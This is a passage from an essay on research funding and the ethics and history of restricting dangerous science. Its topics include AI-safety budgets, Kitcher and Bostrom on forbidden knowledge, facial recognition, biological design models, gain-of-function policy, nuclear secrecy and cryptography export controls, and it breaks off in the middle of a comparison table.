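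The American government mainly favours the use of AI in other sciences. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which will connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and announced more than $320 million in initial investments in December 2025. The White House later pledged $5 billion for a similar purpose. The government's AI Action Plan also recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness, but set no budget for it. Even if the Genesis Mission succeeds, it won't necessarily make defensive technologies arrive before dangerous ones, because faster science can produce both.

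China's priorities are national self-reliance and wide adoption. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" policy with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A national fund for AI companies, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The government also calls for safety research and risk monitoring in its policy documents, but the numerical targets are for adoption.

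These sums are small compared with OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025, which was $19 billion, or $52 million a day. The table shows how long each budget would cover OpenAI's spending at that rate, with £1 worth $1.33.

| Programme | What it favours | Budget | Time OpenAI took to spend as much in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Alignment research | £27 million, partly private | 17 hours |
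| Safeguarded AI | Mathematical guarantees of safety | £59 million | A day and a half |
| Genesis Mission, initial investments | AI for science | $320 million | 6 days |
| White House pledge | AI for science | $5 billion | 3 months |
| China's national AI fund | AI companies | 60 billion yuan | 5 months |

Comparing the public programmes with OpenAI's spending is a little unfair to the programmes, because most of OpenAI's money goes on computing power and much valuable safety research needs people more than chips. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, the Alignment Project could pay for 180 years of work, which is a lot in a small field. The fairest comparison would be with what companies spend on safety research, but they do not publish comparable figures.

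### Computing power as a subsidy

A government can also give researchers time on a public supercomputer. Recipients cannot use it for other expenses, as they could a cash grant, and the government can reserve it for chosen topics. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced chips, which provide about 48 million chip-hours a year if they run constantly. If the government reserved a tenth of that time for safety research, it would be worth nearly $10 million a year at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Each year's share would be worth more than a quarter of the Alignment Project's whole fund and would not require a new grant.

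The US National Science Foundation and its partners began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The first call for proposals favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the pilot has since supported hundreds of projects in many fields. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, far more than the pilot received.

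Companies can also ration computing power by research topic, but they can reverse those decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Outsiders could at least check a public allocation more easily.

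Public supercomputers are still too small for frontier AI experiments. Pilz and colleagues recorded 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Many safety researchers also need to examine the weights of the most capable models, which the companies that own them seldom allow outsiders to do. A government that wants such research done may have to negotiate for access as well as pay for computing time.

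## When is it right to forbid a line of research?

People who want a government to forbid research, and not merely to stop paying for it, usually appeal to harm.

### The argument from harm

1. Research is something people do, and not only something they think or say.
2. A society may limit acts that impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it.
3. Some research imposes such a risk.
4. So a society may limit some research.

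Premise 2 resembles the rule in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that the law may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. The conclusion denies research a blanket exemption but does not show that any particular field should close. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher imagines that broccoli, bananas and bluefish, cooked in the right proportions, would explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Even people who want to keep moral judgments out of science might agree that nobody should look for the recipe.

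Mill is also the best-known defender of free discussion, and he gave four reasons for it. An unpopular opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. A true opinion that nobody challenges turns into a prejudice, and in time people forget what it means. These are good reasons to let scientists state and dispute their conclusions, but they do not cover research activities that express no opinion, such as growing a dangerous virus.

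Kitcher adds that Mill was mainly thinking of opinions about religion and how to live. On this reading, Mill valued free discussion because it helps people pursue "our own good in our own way". Mill's own principle would then count against research that made this harder for other people. Eigi (2012) explains in *Two Millian Arguments* that Helen Longino, by contrast, reads Mill's defence as covering science too.

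Mill did not protect all speech either. He thought a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the police could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is the same in both cases, but the mob could act on it before anyone had time to reply.

### Experiments, knowledge and later users

An experiment can injure the people who take part in it or live nearby. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated in order to observe the disease. Regulators can usually prevent this kind of harm by changing the procedure, and scientists may still investigate the question another way.

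Knowledge can do harm even if no one builds anything with it. A healthy woman may learn from a genetic test that she will develop an incurable disease, or a finding about a group may lower its members' social standing. Safer laboratories would not prevent these harms. The choices are to leave the question unstudied, to keep the answer from some people, or to change how society reacts to it.

Most of the worry about AI research concerns what later users will do with it. The physicist Percy Bridgman thought society should decide how to use a discovery, so its discoverer was not responsible for the uses. The philosopher Heather Douglas replies that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless, and that others often lack the expertise to foresee the dangers for them (Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* sets out both views). Kitcher argues that researchers count as pure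 only if they can justify ignoring the likely uses of their work. A particle physicist probably can, but a rocket engineer can't do so by saying that other people choose the targets.

### Kitcher on questions better left alone

Kitcher's most controversial example concerns harm from knowledge. Suppose people once openly believed that a disadvantaged group was naturally unsuited to certain desirable jobs. They now reject this belief in public, but many still half believe it, and scientists propose to test it. Kitcher thinks some research on sex, race and inherited behaviour fits this description, and he argues that such research should not go ahead if two asymmetries hold.

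- **The political asymmetry.** If people take the results to support the old belief, it revives, programmes that help the group lose support, and its members' lives get worse. If the results count against the belief, hardly anything improves.
- **The epistemic asymmetry.** People give the belief more credit than the evidence warrants. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so a careful judge would give the belief a probability of about 0.5, but most people will treat it as nearly certain.

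Suppose there is a 70% chance that people will take the results as confirming the belief, which would lower the group's well-being by 10 units, and a 30% chance that they will take them as refuting it, which would leave the group's well-being unchanged. The expected change in the group's well-being is −7 units. Kitcher thinks it is wrong to make the worst-off people even worse off when the research has so little chance of producing knowledge.

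He has better evidence for the epistemic asymmetry than for the political one. From the nineteenth-century skull measurers onwards, researchers have repeatedly announced natural inequalities that later work failed to support. He concedes that showing the political effects would take a lot of detailed sociology.

Kitcher nevertheless opposes a legal ban. People who held the old belief would conclude that the government was hiding an unwelcome truth, and the researchers could pose as heirs of Galileo. He expects withdrawing public funds to backfire in the same way. He also has little faith in voluntary restraint, because the researchers most attracted to these questions are the least likely to accept his account of the evidence. In his view, then, researchers have a moral duty that nobody can usefully enforce, and he wants more study of when open debate corrects errors and when it fails to.

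### The replies to Kitcher

Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected in 2007 that if conscientious researchers withdrew, they would leave the field to people who thought the inequalities were deserved. According to Eigi, Kitcher answered that in some cases nobody would take up the abandoned work, and in others conscientious researchers could still expose the errors of those who did. His answer seems right for a small field, but it requires critics to keep studying the subject they are supposed to leave alone. Aikin and Talisse later proposed norms for how scientists and others should communicate controversial findings.

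Ceci and Williams (2009) argue in *The scientific truth must be pursued* that bad politics causes the harm, and that prejudice is older than the science. They think the environment explains racial and sex differences in IQ scores. But they point out that James Flynn, who documented the large rise in scores across generations, credited his whole contribution to psychology to his dispute with Arthur Jensen, who defended a genetic explanation. Courts later used Flynn's findings to overturn death sentences. This is good evidence that research on an offensive hypothesis can help the people it offends, and it weakens Kitcher's claim that they have nothing to gain.

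In an opposing essay published alongside theirs, the neuroscientist Steven Rose argues that there is nothing to find. Measures of heritability apply within one population in one environment, so they cannot explain a difference between groups living in different conditions. If he is right, the research wastes money as well as doing harm. But reviewers could reject bad proposals because they waste money, without judging their social effects.

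Eigi would rely on criticism instead of abstention. Following Longino, she argues that a research community produces knowledge only if it provides places for criticism, shares standards, responds to objections and treats its members as intellectual equals. Outsiders can refuse to accept the claims of a field that ignores its critics. This avoids censorship, but it protects the group only if the public also notices that the field has lost credibility, which the epistemic asymmetry makes doubtful.

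Other writers think Kitcher asks for too little or too much. Kourany (2016), in *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?*, argues for tighter restrictions on such research, because scientific freedom already has widely accepted limits. Mercer, in *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, replies that most people judge individuals as individuals, so findings about groups would change little. He also claims that universities already discourage unpopular research through funding, hiring and publication. His evidence is a few Canadian cases, mostly about other subjects. Still, informal pressure like this can restrict research without anyone having to defend a rule.

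### Information hazards

Knowledge can also be dangerous because it is true and someone can use it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines such a hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His types include the following:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details.
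- An attention hazard comes from drawing people's notice to something already known.

Attention hazards make bans awkward to write, because malicious people can learn where to look from a public list of forbidden experiments. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. A regulator can reduce this risk by restricting equipment or broad classes of work, but broader rules also stop more harmless research.

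### The vulnerable world

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe compare invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably destroys the civilisation that invents it. Their vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly perish unless it has extraordinary powers of policing or global government. They claim only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

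In one thought experiment, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this. If he stays silent, other physicists may discover it too. But if he warns the American government and it bans nuclear physics outside secret laboratories, people will wonder why, and some of them will work it out.

Once the method is public, nearly everyone has to refrain from using it. If 10 million people could build the bomb and one in a million wanted to, about ten would try. Halving the number who wanted to would still leave about five, and the chance of at least one attempt would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Bostrom and van der Merwe therefore consider constant surveillance. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would respond.

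Many readers find mass surveillance intolerable as a remedy. Bostrom and van der Merwe agree that it could protect despots from rebellion or let a majority impose its views on every part of life, and they do not say whether it would be worth the cost. Even building the system without using it would be risky, because a later government could switch it on. A commenter on the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends Bostrom, saying that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse could kill billions. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on government.

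The case for restricting research still stands despite the objection to surveillance, which may even strengthen it. A government needs to watch everyone only after a cheap and deadly method has spread. If it can restrict a few laboratories beforehand, it may never need that surveillance. But secrecy may only delay the discovery, as the Szilard story shows, so the restriction is most useful if people spend the extra time building defences.

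### A test with five parts

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask before forbidding a line of research.

| Question | Who supports asking it |
|---|---|
| How large and how likely is the harm? | Mill, who allowed legal limits only to prevent harm to others; Kitcher, who weighs the expected effect on the worst-off |
| How directly does the research lead to it? | Mill, in the case of the corn dealer; Ceci and Williams, who blame harm on later political decisions |
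| Could people reverse it? | Bostrom and van der Merwe, who point out that nobody can un-invent a technology |
| What benefits would a ban forgo? | Ceci and Williams, who cite Flynn's unexpected discoveries; Polanyi, who thought nobody could foresee the uses of research |
| Would a milder measure do? | Mill, on the sale of poisons; Kitcher, who expects bans to backfire; Eigi, who prefers criticism |

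Mill's discussion of poisons is the best guide to the last question. He suggested that sellers label poisons and record each buyer's name, address and purpose. He did not want to ban them or require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because they have innocent uses. When comparing a ban with a milder rule, only the difference between them should count. If screening removes 50% of a risk and a ban removes 60%, the extra 10 percentage points have to justify the loss of all the research that the ban would stop.

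No formula combines the answers, but a ban is hard to defend if the harm depends on many later choices that the law could control, or if a milder rule would work nearly as well. In Kitcher's own case, a ban fails on the second point, since he thinks it would make things worse.

### Facial recognition

Toby Walsh makes a clear case against facial recognition research. He told Research Professional News that the technology is troubling both when it works, because it allows surveillance on a larger scale, and when it fails, because "You can't change your face." A person whose face is in a police database can't replace it as they could a leaked password.

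The case is stronger against research on identifying members of a persecuted group by their faces. In September 2019 four researchers asked the publisher Wiley to retract a paper on recognising the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. The Prindle Institute reports that Wiley refused because the paper was about a technology, not its application. Critics also doubted that the Uyghur students whose faces were used in the study had given informed consent. Wiley's distinction is plausible for a general method of matching images, but much less so for a program that identifies Uyghurs.

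*Computer-Vision Research Powers Surveillance Technology* (Kalluri and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference to some 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. These findings show that surveillance is a regular use of the research, but not that any one paper was necessary or that every system in the patents would do harm.

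Police forces are among the main defenders of facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests with the help of live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people. Supporters argue that the technology is more accurate than officers' memories and can help find missing children.

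Research also exposes faults in facial recognition systems. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported tests of one that police used to search stored photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. A ban on all facial recognition research would have prevented these tests while police went on using the system.

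Milder measures already exist. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race or political opinions. It also forbids most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes, imminent threats and missing people. The law exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Applying the five questions leads to roughly the same approach, because the harm is serious and hard for a victim to undo, but depends on governments and companies that the law can reach.

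That reasoning fails when the government is the danger, since European rules do not protect anyone in Xinjiang. A ban on European research would not protect them much either, because China has many specialists of its own. Journals and universities can still refuse to help with systems that identify members of an ethnic minority, where the research leads directly to persecution and little benefit is lost by refusing.

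### AI models that design biological agents

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and can propose sequences that do not occur in nature. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In September, King and colleagues reported in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* that they had used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame the resistance of three bacterial strains to the natural virus.

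Defenders see such results as the reason to continue. Viruses of this kind might treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics, and related models could speed up work on vaccines and enzymes. Whittlestone and Clarke list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the systems that could greatly improve the treatment of disease. In 2024 scores of protein designers signed a statement that the benefits of current AI tools in their field far outweighed the dangers. They also promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences.

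Defenders can also point to technical limits. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) that existing tools could design simple things such as toxins but not a new virus, and that the data needed to train them to design one were lacking. The viruses announced six months later only partly weaken this conclusion, because King's team started from a small, well-studied virus that is harmless to people, and a human virus would be much harder to design. Anyone who wanted to use a dangerous design would also have to make and test it in a laboratory.

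The critics' best evidence concerns safeguards. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., October 2025) describes how a team led by Microsoft researchers used freely available models to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins. The software that DNA suppliers use to check orders missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the redesigned proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. It also restricted access to some of its data and methods, treating its findings as an information hazard.

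As another safeguard, Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Black and colleagues showed later in 2025 that further training on sequences from 110 human viruses restored some of the missing ability. Anyone with the model's weights and modest computing power could attempt this, and developers cannot recall weights already downloaded. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that only about 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards.

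A ban on the whole area would still fail the test, because it would stop much medical research to prevent misuse by a few people. Milder measures are available. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in 2026, would leave most biological data open and control access to the small part that would most help a model to design dangerous viruses. DNA suppliers can check both the order and the customer, a modern version of Mill's poison register. Bostrom and van der Merwe also suggest licences for genetic engineering and limits on who may own a DNA synthesis machine.

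The answer changes for a model trained to make human viruses deadlier or more contagious. The possible harm is enormous, the research leads to it almost directly, and nobody could reverse a pandemic. Such a model might help vaccine researchers prepare for new strains, but they could do much of that work under strict controls. A government therefore has good grounds to forbid the work outside a few licensed laboratories and to forbid any public release of the weights.

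### Who has to prove what?

People who agree on all five questions may still disagree about what to do when the answers are uncertain. On the precautionary view, whoever wants to take the risk must show that it is acceptable. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weak version for the environment, in which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Bostrom and van der Merwe argue against waiting because governments need years to negotiate controls, and a danger may become clear only days before somebody exploits it.

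On the permissive view, whoever wants a ban must justify it. Kitcher gives free inquiry "the benefit of any doubt" even in the field he thinks researchers should leave. Ceci and Williams ask who would be wise enough to decide which questions scientists may study. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because banning a medicine or a vaccine also carries risks.

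A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose research would bring a benefit *b* if it is safe and a net loss *h* if it is dangerous, and the probability of danger is *p*. Allowing it has the better expected result when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

If the harm from a line of research would be as large as the benefit, a ban is justified only if the probability of harm is above 50%. If the harm would be 999 times as large, a probability above 0.1% is enough. A precautionary ban is therefore reasonable for catastrophes and excessive for ordinary harms. But anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any benefit, so those who want a ban should first have to describe a credible path from the research to the harm.

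Once critics can describe how a line of research could lead to irreversible harm, it is fair to ask the researchers to show that their safeguards work. Critics of models trained on dangerous human viruses can describe such a path, and experiments have defeated one of the safeguards, so the burden of proof now falls on the developers. For most facial recognition research, it stays with those who want a ban, because they would have to show that limits on use cannot prevent the harm.

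## What did restrictions on research achieve in biology, physics and cryptography?

A morally justified ban can still fail because researchers ignore it, move the work elsewhere or exploit loopholes in its wording. Scientists and governments have tried to restrict research in several fields since the 1940s, with mixed results. The longest-lasting restrictions did not always prevent what people feared.

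### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

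University scientists almost everywhere seem to have respected the pause. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme whose scientists used the new methods. Outsiders learned the programme's true scale only around 1990.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California, and the scientists replaced the pause with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier work. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. The organisers had left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

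NIH, which funds medical research in the United States, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It could enforce them because they were a condition of its grants, while companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted cloning a rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the clones, and it repeated the work with an approved carrier. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost research grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's permission.

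NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared. By the early 1980s most of the experiments no longer needed NIH approval. The main drawback of the restrictions was a delay of a few years for some researchers, especially those studying tumour viruses. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the episode was a mistake. The case is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves for a short time. Since most of the experiments turned out to be harmless, it gives no reason to think that restraint prevented a disaster.

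The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk work.

### Pathogens made more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. It worries people when it makes a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led flu researchers to stop such work for a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

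In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for projects likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause applied to every federal agency, and an agency's head could waive it only for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that officials also asked scientists without federal money to stop voluntarily.

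Kawaoka told Greenfieldboyce (2014) of the American broadcaster NPR that he would not start any new projects. The pause affected 21 projects, and 10 of them later received exceptions, according to figures from NIH's director in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

Compliance with a narrow rule is harder to judge for work near its boundary, where much depends on how officials interpret the rule. In 2016 NIH staff questioned a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses with a clone of the MERS virus. The staff and a review committee eventually decided that the pause did not cover the charity's research, according to emails described by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

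NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. By then some researchers' plans were out of date, as Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* noted. The new system handled very few cases. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the department's preparedness office, lists four:

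- Two flu projects received approval with changes. Scientific reviewers had already judged both worthwhile in 2013, but NIH did not release the money for the disputed experiments until 2019.
- A third project, referred in 2019, went ahead without the part that would have enhanced a pathogen.
- The department rejected the enhancement work in a fourth project in 2024, and NIH funded none of it.

Four cases in about seven years could mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, or that officials referred too little of it for review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the department in 2023 to define its terms so that officials would identify risky proposals consistently. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had not done so by December 2025.

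In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, described in Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, many of them for basic studies that might lead to drugs or vaccines. It also described an NIH letter that listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests.

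The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared in July 2026. It bars federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent panel will review borderline proposals, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Designing a pathogen purely on a computer is still allowed unless a listed foreign country, institution or individual is involved.

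Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, praised the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), noting that it would prohibit work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But some supporters of stricter control find it vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, quoted in Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The 2025 order had already caused this problem. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* cites reports that researchers and NIH's own policy office struggled to apply the order's criteria uniformly.

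As of October 2026, the policy is still not fully in operation. Agencies have until mid-November to send research institutions their guidance, and the 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review panel are in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The policy does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, because stopping their research would require a new law.

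Nobody knows whether these restrictions have made people safer. The US Government Accountability Office found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but not on how far it has directly led to vaccines and treatments.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally infect bacteria. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells. The group thought nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, and urged scientists not to try without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

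Researchers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium the same year. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for some research, including the creation of mirror organisms. But no government had passed a law against this research by September 2026, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网), and scientists disagreed about whether it was too early for a ban.

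It is difficult to decide how early in the research towards a mirror organism a ban should begin. Small mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make larger mirror molecules easier to produce but would also be a big step towards a living mirror cell.

Mirror life is the best example of scientists acting before a danger exists. It is weak evidence about whether scientists would obey a restriction, because nobody can create mirror life yet. They have also given up little by holding back so far, but that could change if mirror drugs become profitable.

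### Nuclear secrecy

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing results on fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. American journals voluntarily started withholding papers on fission the following year. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The silence had drawn attention to the research it was meant to hide, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

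Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called restricted data, which includes all information about how to design or make atomic weapons unless the government declassifies it. This information is "born secret", meaning the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document.

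The government tested this rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge forbade publication. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

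Secrecy did not keep the atomic bomb from determined governments. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with help from spies, who may have saved it a year or two. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, to find out how much secrecy could achieve. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought credible.

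A bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants and years of work to produce. Control of these materials, together with treaties and alliances, probably does more than secrecy to explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Secrecy also had drawbacks. The 1946 Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain, its wartime partner, and some fusion power research remained classified until the 1990s.

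### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, was mostly government work until the 1970s, when academics invented methods that let strangers communicate securely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that published research would help its targets. In 1978 officials put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

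The NSA's director then sought a compromise. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida was the only member to dissent.

Some researchers let the NSA review their papers, and it seldom objected, but the field grew quickly whether or not the agency approved. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

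Export law was a stronger tool. The government treated encryption software as a weapon, and in the 1990s it usually let companies export it freely only if its keys were short, often 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. A 128-bit key would have taken the same computers 2⁸⁸ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

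The export rules hurt American software companies and failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, who could write their own or download Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP. They also did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys made for export, and that an attacker could trick a visitor's browser into using them.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing system restrained it unlawfully. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government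 relaxed the export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent than *Bernstein*, which people often cite as settled law though it isn't. In *Junger*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Both cases would help a researcher who wanted to publish a new AI training method. They would help a company much less if the government limited the size of its training runs, because running thousands of chips for months is more an act than a statement.

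### Edited embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and later generations can inherit the change. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited this use by law. China had guidelines against it, with weak penalties.

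In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none warned about them publicly.

Almost all of He Jiankui's colleagues condemned him for implanting edited embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made the practice a crime in 2021. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019 but met strong opposition and did not carry them out. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and that none explicitly permitted it.

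The norm therefore survived, with stronger laws behind it, but only after three children had been exposed to the risk. Patients have lost little because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos. Commercial interest is growing, though. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

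### The cases compared

| What people restricted | Who decided | How long it lasted | Did researchers obey? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists, then NIH | Pause of seven months; guidelines since 1976, much looser after 1978 | Mostly; the Soviet weapons programme ignored it | A few years' delay for some fields |
| Federal funding for enhancing three kinds of virus | White House | October 2014 to December 2017 | Apparently, with disputes at the boundary | 21 projects interrupted |
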